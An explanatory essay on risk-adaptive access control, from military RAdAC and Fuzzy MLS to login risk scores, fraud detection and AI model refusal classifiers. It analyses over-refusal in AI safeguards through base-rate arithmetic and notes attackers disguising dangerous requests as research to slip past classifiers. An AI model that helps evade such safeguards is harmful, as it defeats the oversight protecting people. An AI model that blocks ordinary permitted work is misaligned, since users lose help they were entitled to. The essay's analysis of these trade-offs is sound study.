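# Risk-adaptive access control and its lessons for AI refusals that depend on context

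## What it means for permission to depend on risk

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may do what, such as open a file, log in to an account, or send a payment. Its simplest form is a fixed rule, such as one that lets only payroll staff read the salary file. An adaptive rule depends on the circumstances of the request as well as the person's role. It might let a payroll clerk read the file from her office laptop in the afternoon, but if she tries from an unknown phone at three in the morning, the system asks for more proof of her identity or refuses access.

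*Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), a network security guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the two approaches criteria-based and score-based. A criteria-based system grants a request that meets every item on a list. A score-based system adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. The guide also separates systems that judge each request alone from systems that track the user's recent activity. Its example is a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day but one day opens more than 100. Her role permits all of these requests. Only a system that tracks her recent activity can detect the change, which may mean that a thief is using her account.

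### Defence, logins, payments and AI

Defence agencies developed risk-adaptive access control (RAdAC) for classified information. It weighs the estimated risk of each request against the need for the information, under a policy that can change with the situation. Robert McGraw of the US National Security Agency presented the model at a NIST workshop in September 2009. Under the traditional rules, a soldier without the right security clearance cannot see a classified document, even in an emergency. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* rejects the assumption behind these rules that sharing is always more dangerous than withholding. Troops under heavy fire may need information whatever the chance that it leaks, so RAdAC lets need outweigh risk where the policy allows it. The US government's definition, in NIST's glossary entry *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control*, includes operational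 need, risk and "heuristics", meaning lessons from earlier decisions, as factors in the decision.

Websites adopted adaptive rules because a fixed rule that accepts any correct password also admits a thief who has stolen one. A second proof at every login, such as a code from a phone, would stop many such thieves, but most people don't turn it on. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) cites adoption rates of 2.5% on Twitter and about 4% on Facebook. Risk-based authentication, also called adaptive authentication, is a compromise in which the login system asks for extra proof of identity only when the login looks unusual. Its purpose is to prevent account takeover, the use of a person's account by someone else.

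Fraud scoring applies similar reasoning to payments. The bank receives only a few facts about a card payment (merchant, card, amount, time) and must approve or decline an online purchase within milliseconds. Software supplements these facts by comparing the purchase with the cardholder's habits, then estimates the probability of fraud. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), describe a system in which the most suspicious payments go to investigators, who phone the cardholder to check them.

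AI developers now do something close to this. How much help a model gives can depend on who is asking and what they have done before, as well as on the question. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is one example. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company trains smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to check every request, and the files and search results the model reads, for dangerous material. When a classifier flags a question about virology or hacking, a less capable model usually answers instead. Vetted professionals can get fewer refusals through trusted access programmes.

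### The loop

All four families follow the same loop. The system takes in signals, which are pieces of information about a request, such as device, location, account age or wording. It combines them into a risk score, a number that estimates how likely the request is to be harmful, or how much harm to expect from it. It then compares the score with a threshold, the score at which its response changes. The outcome feeds back into the system and alters later scores.

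A login from the user's usual laptop in their usual city produces a low risk score, and the user gets straight in. A login from a new device in a new country produces a higher score, and the system requires a step-up check, which is an extra proof such as a code or a hardware key. If the score is higher still, the system may block the attempt. The results depend heavily on where the operator sets the threshold for the extra check. If it is too low, as Wiefling and colleagues point out, every login triggers the check and the user might as well have ordinary two-factor authentication. If it is too high, the system never requires the check, and anyone with a stolen password gets in.

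Refusal is one of several possible responses. A score-based system in NIST's scheme can instead reduce a user's privileges, so that she can read a file but not change it. Fallback applies the same approach to an AI model, giving the user something, but less than she asked for.

Feedback is the hardest step to do well. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, so the bank quickly learns whether payments were fraudulent for only a small, unrepresentative sample. It learns of more frauds when cardholders dispute a charge, often much later. A payment that nobody disputes counts as genuine after a set period, perhaps a month, even if it was a fraud that the cardholder overlooked. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues complain that most research on fraud detection ignores this and assumes that correct labels arrive every day. An AI developer is probably worse placed than a bank. Anthropic invites users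 to report requests that its classifiers blocked by mistake, and uses the reports to narrow the safeguards, but nobody reports that a model helped them do harm.

### Why most alarms are wrong

A detector produces a false positive when it treats a legitimate request as harmful, and a false negative when it treats a harmful request as legitimate. The number of each that an operator sees depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are actually harmful.

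Suppose that 1,000,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. The detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms. It also raises 9,999 false ones, because 1% of 999,900 is 9,999. Writing *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of harmful requests that the detector catches and *f* for the share of legitimate requests that it flags:

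precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*) = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

Fewer than one in a hundred of the example detector's alarms are right, even though most people would call it very accurate. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Catching more of the harmful requests would hardly help, since even if the detector caught all 100, only about 1% of its alarms would be right. Reducing false positives helps much more. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 9% of alarms are right, and at 0.01%, nearly half are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines the same problem in software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits how well such a system can work. For a small office network with two intrusions a day, he calculated that even a detector that missed nothing would need a false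 alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right.

Axelsson had to assume his base rate, but the rate for payment fraud has been measured. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) counts about 17.06 million fraudulent card payments out of 111.05 billion in 2024. That is roughly 154 per million, not far from the invented figure of 100. Applied to those payments, the detector from the example would raise about 1.1 billion false alarms a year, or three million a day.

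No bank has the staff to investigate three million false alarms a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may ignore further alerts once too many prove false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he judged from studies of operators in power stations and paper mills that most people would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false.

Whether to act on a doubtful alarm then depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Refusing every flagged request in the example stops 95 harmful ones and turns away 9,999 legitimate ones, about 105 for each harm prevented. That is worth doing only if one harmful request does more harm than 105 wrongful refusals. The average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76. At that ratio, a bank that blocked every flagged payment would lose money unless each wrongful block cost it less than about 72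 cents, counting the annoyed customer and the lost sale. Much of the design effort in these systems therefore goes into responses milder than refusal. A step-up check takes an honest user half a minute. A phone call is a greater burden, so the bank saves it for the highest scores.

The trade-off is different for biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic, so the company accepted many false positives. Some were absurd. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026), a journalist describes triggering a downgrade by asking "What is protein?", though the same question soon got a normal answer. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut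 biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. That is a large improvement for users, but in the worked example, an 85% cut that lost no true alarms would still leave about 1,500 alarms, of which only 6% would be right.

### What a system can know about the person asking

The other way to raise precision is to find signals that sort requests into groups with different base rates. In the European figures, 0.068% of remote card payments were fraudulent in 2024, compared with 0.003% of in-person payments. The same imperfect detector would be right in about 6% of its alarms on remote payments and 0.3% on in-person ones. So a bank is right to be more suspicious of remote payments, and one that ignored the difference would waste most of its effort on in-person payments.

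The wording of a request to an AI is often not enough to separate legitimate users from dangerous ones. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, so a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question. Anthropic counts its biology classifier as correct when it flags this kind of dual-use research, meaning work that could serve either purpose. A virologist with a legitimate question would consider the flag a false positive, and she would be right by the definition above. A developer can therefore report few false positives while turning away an entire profession, so published error rates for AI safeguards need careful reading.

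Telling the virologist from the poisoner requires facts about the person, and some facts are more reliable than others. Verified context consists of facts about the user that someone has checked, such as their identity or a doctor's employment confirmed by a hospital. Claimed context consists of facts that the user only states in the conversation, such as "I am a doctor". For the equivalent problem with machines, NIST says that an organisation should recognise its own devices by credentials it issued, and should not rely on information it cannot authenticate, such as a network address that a device can fake.

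Much of the information these systems use is neither a checked fact nor the user's own claim. OpenAI, for instance, has begun rolling out a model that predicts a user's age. Inferred signals like this are best ranked by how hard they are to fake. Anyone can fool a login system that reads location from an internet address by routing traffic through the right country. Wiefling and colleagues instead tested the time a message takes to travel from the server to the user's device and back, and found that an attacker would need access to a device physically in the target area.

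### What an attacker gains

An attacker facing a fixed rule needs the credential. Stealing it may be easy, but without it, changing the device, hour or wording makes no difference. An adaptive rule takes many inputs, and the attacker can alter some of them to seek a more favorable decision. One such input is the size of a payment. The EBA and ECB suggest that low-value card fraud may reflect attempts to avoid detection or extra authentication. The evidence is only suggestive, since the average fraudulent card payment was still about twice the size of the average card payment.

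A system that uses feedback to learn what is normal for each user can also gradually learn to treat an attacker's behavior as normal. Axelsson listed this among the known problems of anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine.

Each response also shows an attacker which inputs work, so operators keep their methods secret. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had to make up the sample rules in their paper because the real ones were confidential. *Is This Really You?* (Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth, 2020) reports that online services did not disclose how they scored logins, but the researchers could still study from outside which signals eight popular services used. At best, secrecy delays attackers. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has produced any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The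 charge covers biology but not hacking, and Anthropic notes that it applies where false-positive rates are lowest. If it applied where false positives are common, most of the charges would fall on honest users.

An operator can also set a hard limit, a level of risk above which the system refuses a request whoever asks and whatever the reason. This works well for a classified file, because the file's owner has marked it secret and nothing the reader types can change the marking. A request to an AI model has no such marking, so the classifier has to infer the danger from what the user wrote. A hard limit on AI help therefore still depends on a signal that the attacker supplies, and Anthropic reports that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

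## How military access control weighed risk against need

The United States protects its military secrets with a system that dates from the 1940s. Officials mark each document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its disclosure could do. Investigators check a person's background before granting a clearance at one of those levels. To open a document, a reader needs a high enough clearance and a "need to know" its contents.

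By the early 2000s this system was keeping information from people who needed it. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, examined the problem in its report *Horizontal Integration*. The panel found that clearances came so slowly that many soldiers were "in practical terms, unclearable" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2004). It also had in mind police, firefighters and medics, who, according to Reason's *Open-Source National Security*, had become front-line troops against terrorism but had had almost no access to national intelligence.

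People worked around the classification rules. Imagery from Predator drones over Iraq was officially unclassified, and troops protected it with improvised practices, as Secrecy News reported in *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004). Officials also marked documents below their proper level to make them easier to carry between meetings. Each exception may have been sensible, but nobody could tell how much risk they added up to. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, by McGraw of the NSA, describes the same problem with commanders who share secrets in the field. They may understand the local consequences, but they are unlikely to know the consequences for everyone else.

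J. William Leonard, who then oversaw government secrecy, broadly agreed with JASON's critique. He pointed out that since September 2001 agencies had been free to share secrets with uncleared people in an emergency. JASON complained that the system had no "knob" for adjusting the trade-off by degrees, toward security in quiet times and toward operations in a crisis.

### A tolerable number of leaks

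The JASON panel proposed that the nation first set limits on the risk it would accept, namely the loss of X secret and Y top secret documents a year and a probability Z that an adversary compromises a given source. Every operation carries some risk, so a limit of zero would stop them all. Once the limits are set, agencies should share more information until the risk reaches them. Secrecy News quotes the panel's statement of the goal: "We actually want to maximize information flow".

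*Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) describes the plan in three phases. The organization learns to measure risk, then caps the risk it will take with any one document, then caps the expected damage across the whole organization. It measures risk per transaction because a document's exposure depends on how someone reads it. Showing it once on a secure screen to a cleared person ("soft access") is less risky than handing that person a paper copy ("hard access").

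JASON proposed measuring such risks in access tokens. One token represented the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document, on screen only, for one day. Riskier kinds of access would require more tokens. Managers would pass tokens down the hierarchy and grant requests for extra ones. People could also trade tokens, because every kind of access was measured in the same unit.

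The JASON panel gave no formula for pricing tokens, so they are little more than a metaphor. Secrecy News objected that JASON treated overclassification as a design fault and ignored how secrecy serves an agency's political and bureaucratic interests. An agency that benefits from withholding a document has no reason to want a better estimate of the risk of releasing it.

### Where need may override risk

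RAdAC was a plan for deciding whether to grant access, which McGraw divides into seven steps. Suppose, for example, that an army medic with no clearance, using an ordinary laptop at a field hospital, asks for a secret report on enemy positions.

In step 1 the system estimates the risk of granting the request. It makes separate estimates for the person, the equipment and the surroundings, and then a combined one. In step 2 it compares each estimate with the level the policy accepts for this report. The medic has no clearance and her laptop is poorly protected, so at least two of the estimates are too high.

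If all the risks had been acceptable, the system would have gone to step 3 and checked whether the policy also requires proof of need. If it didn't, the medic would have received the report immediately. Instead, her request goes to step 4, where the system checks whether the policy allows need to override these particular risks under present conditions. A policy might allow need to override the risk of a weak laptop during an attack, but never the risk of an unvetted reader. Under such a policy, the system refuses the medic at this step without considering how badly she needs the report.

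If the policy allows an override, the system assesses her need in step 5. Her unit, location or rank may count as evidence, or a superior may have to vouch for her. In step 6 the system compares that evidence with the policy's standard, which can be more demanding when the risk is high, and grants access only if she meets every requirement. In step 7 it stores the decision and the reasons for it. The owners of the information can then adjust their policy, and the system can use the record in later decisions.

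In RAdAC, need is a reason to grant access, whereas the traditional system used it only as a further ground for refusal. Under the traditional system, a general with every clearance could still be refused for lacking a need to know.

McGraw's two accounts differ on how much risk a need can justify. The paper allows for situations in which need outweighs risk, however severe the risk is. The slides for the 2009 workshop, also titled *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, show two thresholds. Risk below the normal threshold doesn't prevent access. A critical need can override risk between the normal and maximum thresholds, but no need can override risk above the maximum. The version with a maximum is easier to defend, because without one, anyone who can fake a desperate enough need can obtain anything.

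A need might not be hard to fake. McGraw wanted need to be measured on a scale, not answered yes or no, but the slides list "determining operational need" among the unsolved problems, along with measuring trust in people who have no clearance. A computer can look up the medic's unit and rank but not whether a patient will die without the report, so her urgency remains an unverified claim until a superior confirms it.

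### Turning temptation into a number

McGraw left the calculation of risk to others. A team from IBM and the Department of Defense had already worked out one method. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, define the risk of letting someone read a document as an expected loss:

risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorized disclosure

Value here means the damage a leak would do. Officials already estimate this roughly when they choose a classification level, and each level typically represents about ten times the damage of the level below. A document at sensitivity level *ol* therefore has a value of approximately *a*^*ol*, where *a* might be 10.

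The probability is harder. Cheng and colleagues split it into the chance that the reader gives in to temptation and the chance that the reader lets something slip. For the first they define a temptation index:

TI = *a*^(*ol* − *sl*) / (*m* − *ol*)

Here *sl* is the reader's clearance level. The top of the fraction compares what the document is worth with what the organization would trust this reader to hold. If it would trust John with secrets worth $10 million and the document is worth $100 million, the ratio is 10. The bottom of the fraction makes temptation rise with the document's sensitivity even when the gap between the document's level and the reader's stays the same. The constant *m* is a level above any that the system handles. As the document's level, *ol*, approaches *m*, the index goes to infinity, and Cheng and colleagues hold that a machine should not make decisions about documents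 that sensitive.

The index never reaches zero. This is deliberate, since on their account people with high clearances commit most leaks of classified information.

A temptation index can be far greater than 1, so it is not yet a probability. An S-shaped curve called a sigmoid converts it into one:

P1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(TI − *mid*)))

The constant *mid* is the index at which the chance of a leak is one half, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The traditional rule for military clearances, whose standard formal version is the Bell–LaPadula model, is the extreme case in which the curve becomes a step. In effect, it assigns a leak probability of 0 to readers with a high enough clearance and 1 to everyone else.

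The formula accounts for need through P2, the chance of a slip. Secrets belong to categories, such as a particular weapon or source, and each reader has a degree of membership in each category, from 0 to 1, based on how much their work requires access to it. The organization tolerates more risk of a slip from someone with a strong need, so P2 counts only the part of that risk it won't accept. If a document belongs to several categories, the formula uses the one that gives the highest P2. The two chances combine as P = P1 + P2 − P1 × P2, the usual rule for the probability that at least one of two independent events happens.

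Two boundaries divide the scale of risk into bands. The system allows access below the soft boundary, refuses it above the hard boundary, and allows it with precautions in between. It might record the session in more detail, confine the software that displays the document, or limit how fast information reaches the user. It can also count the risk against the user's risk budget, a cap on the total risk that one user may take on over a period.

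Security officers can move both boundaries when conditions change. Cheng and colleagues use the example of a brokerage that shares its secrets widely during a market panic, when a lack of information can lose a lot of money, and restricts them afterward. A hedge fund manager there might need details about almost any stock, but only a few at a time. The traditional model would have to give the manager access to every category or none. Partial memberships and a budget let the manager look up any stock while limiting how many.

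### A worked example

This example uses *a* = 10, *m* = 6, *k* = 2 and *mid* = 10/3, and ignores the chance of a slip. A document at level 3 has a value of 10³, or 1,000. The soft boundary is 10 and the hard boundary is 600.

A reader with a clearance of 3 has a temptation index of 10⁰ / 3, or about 0.33. The sigmoid turns this into a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁶), about 0.25%, so the risk is about 2.5. A reader with a clearance of 2 has an index of 10 / 3, which equals *mid*, so the probability is one half and the risk is 500.

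| Reader's clearance | Temptation index | Probability of a leak | Risk | Result for a level-3 document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.14% | 1.4 | Allowed |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25% | 2.5 | Allowed |
| 2 | 3.3 | 50% | 500 | Allowed, with a charge |
| 1 | 33 | nearly 100% | 1,000 | Refused |

The traditional rule would refuse the lower two readers. Here the reader one level short gets the document, but access uses up part of her risk budget. If her budget is 1,000, she can do this twice. Cheng and colleagues describe two ways to calculate the deduction. Their general scheme deducts only the risk above the soft boundary, which is 490 each time and leaves her with 20 after two documents. Their prototype deducts the full 500 each time and leaves her with nothing. Under either method, she doesn't have enough left for a third document.

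The two methods differ much more for the reader with a clearance of 3. Under the prototype's method, she would run out of budget after 404 documents. Under the general scheme, she is charged nothing because each access is below the soft boundary. She could read 1,000 documents and run up an expected loss of about 2,500, two and a half times the budget. Cheng and colleagues write that an organization's total risk always stays below the sum of its budgets. That cannot be right if small risks aren't charged, and small risks taken by trusted people are the ones they were worried about. The same gap would help a thief who slowly collects a secret in pieces that each look harmless.

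A single pair of boundaries also produces an odd result at the top of the scale. With these settings, a reader with a clearance of 5 who asks for a level-5 document has a leak probability of only 0.9%. But the document has a value of 100,000, so the risk is about 930 and the system refuses her. Nobody can read level-5 documents unless the operator chooses different numbers.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

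Nobody knows the probability that a particular captain will leak a particular file. Molloy and colleagues report that skeptics often cite Cybenko's essay *Why Johnny Can't Evaluate Security Risk*. If people can't evaluate security risk, then the formulas above present intuition as calculation.

Cheng and colleagues concede the premise, but reply that every access policy is a guess about what people will do, and that theirs only makes the guess explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who defends fixed clearances as the rigorous alternative, because fixed clearances rest on the poor guess that every cleared person is perfectly safe and every uncleared person is certain to leak.

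It is a weaker defense of the numbers themselves. Cheng and colleagues firmly require only that the probabilities rise with temptation, and experienced officers could plausibly put requests in the right order. But an ordering doesn't determine where the hard boundary falls or how many accesses a budget should cover. In the worked example, lowering *mid* from 3.33 to 3 raises the second reader's risk from 500 to about 660, and the system refuses her. Raising it to 4 cuts her risk to about 209, and her budget covers at least four documents instead of two. The order of the readers is the same in all three cases, and no evidence favors one value of *mid* over the others.

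The sample settings in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* produce numbers that relate only loosely to real leaks. Under these settings, a reader with the highest clearance who opens the least sensitive document has a 4.7% probability of disclosing it. Cheng and colleagues surely didn't mean that the most trusted people leak about one in every 21 of the most trivial documents they open, but a budget adds these numbers up as though they were real probabilities.

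Molloy and colleagues also reply that limiting the number of tokens limits the damage even when the risk estimates are inaccurate. But if the true probabilities are ten times the estimates, the expected damage is ten times what the organization thought it had agreed to.

The classification levels are uncertain too. Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, in *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity*, observe that the harm from a leak depends on what the enemy already knows, which the person marking the document usually can't tell. The harm also changes over time. An air strike's target is extremely sensitive an hour before the strike and hardly sensitive an hour after, while the pilot's name may need protection for much longer. They propose replacing each fixed level with a probability distribution that shifts over time, and building it from questions an ordinary official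 could answer, such as how confident she is in the level and whether it is more likely to be too high or too low.

Accounting for this uncertainty can change the estimated risk drastically, because value grows tenfold with each level. In the earlier example, a reader with a clearance of 3 had a risk of 2.5 for a level-3 document. If there were a 10% chance that the document really belonged at level 4, where her risk would be about 9,660, her average risk would be about 970, well past the hard boundary. Cheng and colleagues hoped that uncertain labels would reduce overclassification, because officials would no longer need to choose a higher level to be safe. With these settings, uncertain labels would do the opposite and deny access to the people the document was meant for.

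An agency can correct its guesses about risk if it makes them explicit. A system that records every exception and its estimated risk can compare the estimates with later leaks, whereas an officer who quietly lowers a document's classification leaves no record to learn from. But it is doubtful that an agency could learn much this way, because a foreign intelligence service that obtains a secret does not report it, while cardholders do report fraud.

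### Tests of budgets and markets

Cheng and colleagues intended budgets to reward good use of risk as well as limit it. They proposed that managers compare what each user achieved with the risk that user took, reward those with the best return, and adjust budgets accordingly. They also suggested a market in which someone who expected a large benefit from a risky document could buy risk units from colleagues who had no good use for theirs, using an internal currency with some real value to employees.

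Molloy and colleagues simulated the market and compared it with traditional clearances and with other ways of distributing a fixed amount of risk, including allocation by management in advance. The market produced the best trade-off between risk and benefit while staying under the cap. Traditional clearances did worse and provided no way to track total risk.

The result depends on the assumptions that the simulated employees are rational and selfish, and that people can measure or estimate benefits, risks and damage within reasonable bounds. Skeptics reject the second assumption. The simulation is decent evidence that a market is a good way to distribute risk units if the units reflect actual risk, but it is no evidence that they do.

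A market also creates new ways to cheat. Molloy and colleagues worry about spies who buy access with outside money and employees who hoard units so that others can't work. They would rely on incentives for honest behavior and on trading records, which might expose a buyer whose purchases make no sense.

Experiments with people are rarer. In *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, Liu, Wang and Camp recruited 40 undergraduates and asked them each to find screensavers on five different websites, a task that easily leads to sites full of malicious software. The first 20 students provided a baseline for ordinary behavior. The other 20 worked under a risk budget, with a reward for unused points and a penalty for running out. A browser extension deducted between 10 and 20 points for each visit to a risky site. Liu and colleagues concluded that the budget was very effective at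 suppressing irresponsible behavior.

That is encouraging, but the students could easily save points because the web has plenty of safe screensavers. An intelligence analyst who needs a particular document can't pick a safer one. The prices were also random within their range, and Liu and colleagues remark that nearly random ratings of the websites would have worked as well. So the experiment could test whether people respond to a price on risk, but not whether anyone can set the right price.

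Liu and colleagues also object that nobody had tested Fuzzy MLS on users, that it ignores a person's past choices, and that its decisions are opaque to the people who are supposed to respond to them. The last point seems the most damaging. A budget can encourage prudence only if users can see why opening one document deducts 500 and opening another deducts nothing, and few users will work through the sigmoid function used in the calculation.

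### What was built, and what survives

RAdAC reached the prototype stage. IBM built Fuzzy MLS into System S, an experimental system for analyzing huge streams of data. Users stated the most risk they would accept for an inquiry, and the software offered plans within that limit and showed the price of each.

In *Using the Flask Security Architecture to Facilitate Risk Adaptable Access Controls*, Gregory and Loscocco describe a document server they built at the NSA with a "risk knob", an on-screen control that switched the whole network from one security policy to another. People wrote the policies in advance and turned the knob themselves, and the prototype did not calculate risk. Gregory and Loscocco focused on how to revoke access when a crisis ends, since on an ordinary computer the reader may have printed the document or sent it on by then. They used a viewer that could only display documents,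 running on computers that enforced the restriction. They judged that the systems in common use could not support RAdAC reliably.

McGraw expected a full version of RAdAC in "the 2016 and beyond timeframe" and foresaw resistance from officials who would call it illegal to show secrets to uncleared people. In 2011, *An Attribute Based Framework for Risk-Adaptive Access Control Models*, by Kandala, Sandhu and Bhamidipati, still called RAdAC an emerging concept. None of these papers reports a working deployment. The idea of managing risk also spread slowly. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017) reports that the office overseeing US intelligence agencies was still instructing them in March 2017 to manage risk when they classify information, and it traces the argument for doing so back to at least 1994.

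Parts of the idea survived in less ambitious forms. Kandala and colleagues recast RAdAC as attribute-based access control, in which a policy is a set of conditions on facts about the user, the device, the document, the connection and the purpose. The system records who vouched for each fact and how reliably. An authorized person can also override the system's decision. In their sample policy, a user may read a classified document only if the estimated risk is below a limit, the military is on raised alert, its networks are not under serious attack, and the user's clearance is high enough. Risk has become one more condition to satisfy, which can exclude a cleared user but can't make up for insufficient clearance.

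Much the same happened in zero-trust systems, which do not trust a request just because it comes from inside the organization's network. The score-based version in NIST's 2020 guide resembles RAdAC's first two steps, but its score measures confidence in the request and has no separate term for how much the user needs the file. The score also does not work like a risk budget. If the personnel officer in NIST's example had always opened 100 records a day, that volume would give the system no grounds for refusal, however much damage those records could do.

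## How a login is scored

The military schemes lacked data, since nobody could count how often people with a given clearance leak documents of a given kind. But a website that records its logins can count how often a user has come from a particular network or browser, and how common that network or browser is among all its users. The best-documented risk score for logins comes from those two counts. The site calculates it only after the user has entered the right password, because a login with the wrong password fails whatever the score.

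### The signals

When a browser connects to a website, the server needs an IP address to send its replies to. This number also indicates the network operator (usually an internet provider or an employer) and, less reliably, the country and region. The server's clock gives the hour and day of the week, and the server can measure a message's round-trip time to the user's device. These are all server-observed signals.

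Client-supplied signals come from the user's device. Every browser sends a user agent string, a line of text that names the browser, the operating system and their versions. A script on the login page can collect more, such as the screen size, the language and small differences in how the device draws graphics. The server can't check any of this independently, and an attacker can send false values.

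Signals that the server observes are harder to fake, though not impossible. In *Who Are You?* (2016), the first public evaluation of login scoring, Freeman, Jain and colleagues rate the user agent string as very easy to imitate and the IP address as moderately hard. To imitate the IP address, an attacker has to find a machine on a suitable network to send traffic through. The round-trip time is even harder to fake, because distance sets a minimum that no attacker can beat.

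*What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021) tested 247 signals to see which were worth using. A useful signal had to vary between users, take many possible values and widen the gap between attackers' scores and honest users' scores. Only the IP address was good enough to use alone. Seven other signals that the server observes were worth adding to it: the network operator, the region, the hour, the hour combined with the weekday, and the round-trip time at three levels of rounding. Another 27 signals passed the tests, but the client supplies all of them.

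The client-supplied signals did much better on the last test, which measures the ratio of attackers' average score to honest users' average score. Adding the user agent string to the IP address raised this ratio by 10.3, while the best server-observed addition raised it by 1.75. But the simulated attackers used browser details taken from other users, whereas some real attackers copy the victim's. The 10.3 increase therefore shows only how well the signal works against attackers who don't copy the victim's browser details.

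The strongest addition was a cookie, a small file that the site stores in the browser and recognizes later, but Wiefling and colleagues advise against relying on it. The scoring models they tested never cancel old cookies, so a stolen one would keep lowering the thief's risk score even after it was out of date. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) also state that cookies are not proof of identity, although a site may use them to keep a user logged in for a session.

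### The formula

Freeman and colleagues start from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a login's signals would be if it came from an attacker with how probable they would be if it came from the account's owner. A site can't estimate this ratio directly, because even an honest user may produce a particular combination of address and browser only once. The researchers therefore assume that the signals vary independently of one another, and that an attacker's signals don't depend on whose account it is.

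Wiefling and colleagues use a simplified version, which also assumes that attackers' signals are distributed like those of all logins. For a user *u* and signals *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on:

score = [p(*x*₁) / p(*x*₁ | *u*)] × [p(*x*₂) / p(*x*₂ | *u*)] × … × [p(*u* | attack) / p(*u* | legitimate)]

Here p(*x*₁) is the share of all logins on the site that have that value, and p(*x*₁ | *u*) is the share of this user's logins that have it. The score falls when a value is rare on the site but normal for this user, and rises when it is common on the site but new for this user.

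The last fraction is the account-level term. Its numerator is the chance that an attack targets this account, which the site assumes is the same for every account unless it has better information. Its denominator is the user's share of all legitimate logins. Under that assumption, the term equals the average number of logins per user divided by this user's number. If the average is 4, a user with 40 logins gets 0.1 and a user with one login gets 4, so the second user's risk score starts 40 times higher before any signals are considered.

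A network that a user has never logged in from has a frequency of zero, and the formula can't divide by zero. Smoothing solves this by reserving some probability for unseen values. Suppose a user has logged in nine times from nine different addresses, and the site allows for three unseen ones. Each of the twelve gets a frequency of 1/12, where simple counting would give 1/9 to each known address and zero to the others. Freeman and colleagues also group addresses by network operator and country. A new address from the user's usual operator therefore gets a higher frequency than one from a country where the user has never logged in.

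Because the score treats all logins as a model of attackers, if two networks are both new to the user and have the same smoothed frequency, the one used by fewer people on the site gets the lower score. The full formula in *Who Are You?* can correct for this odd result by multiplying each signal's fraction by a reputation term, the probability that a login with that value is an attack, which the site estimates from its records of past abuse.

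### A worked example

Suppose a user's usual network accounts for 2% of all logins on the site and 80% of hers. Her usual browser accounts for 10% of all logins and 90% of hers. She logs in about as often as the average user, so the account-level term is 1. A login from her usual network and browser scores (0.02 / 0.80) × (0.10 / 0.90), or about 0.003.

Now a login arrives from a network and a browser she has never used, each as common on the site as her usual one. After smoothing, their frequencies for her are 0.2% and 1%. The score is (0.02 / 0.002) × (0.10 / 0.01) = 100, about 36,000 times higher than for the previous login.

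| Network | Browser | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 0.025 × 0.11 | 0.003 |
| Usual | Unfamiliar | 0.025 × 10 | 0.25 |
| Unfamiliar | Usual | 10 × 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | 10 × 10 | 100 |

With a threshold of 10, the site would require a step-up check only in the last case. The login in the third row could come from the user on holiday with her own laptop, or from a thief who has found out which browser she uses. Both score 1.1, so no threshold can separate them. Freeman and colleagues also allow for a second, higher threshold at which the site refuses the login.

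The score is a ratio, and turning it into a probability requires a base rate. If one login in 10,000 is an attack, a score of 100 means the chance of an attack is about 1%. A threshold near 10,000 would produce the fewest mistakes and let this login through, but sites have good reason to set it much lower. If a takeover costs €100, accepting the login has an expected cost of about €1, while a half-minute step-up check costs about 17 cents of the user's time at €20 an hour.

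*Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) proposes that a bank convert the signals into the probability that the person is an impostor, then accept, challenge or reject the login, whichever has the lowest expected cost. The costs include friction for the user and loss of privacy as well as money. This is a more principled way to choose a threshold than trial and error, but it needs well-calibrated probabilities, which few sites can produce because confirmed takeovers are so rare.

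### Tests on real logins

Freeman and colleagues tested their score at LinkedIn. They built up six months of login history, then scored about 300,000 legitimate logins and two sets of real attacks from the following six months. One set came from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and the other involved accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised.

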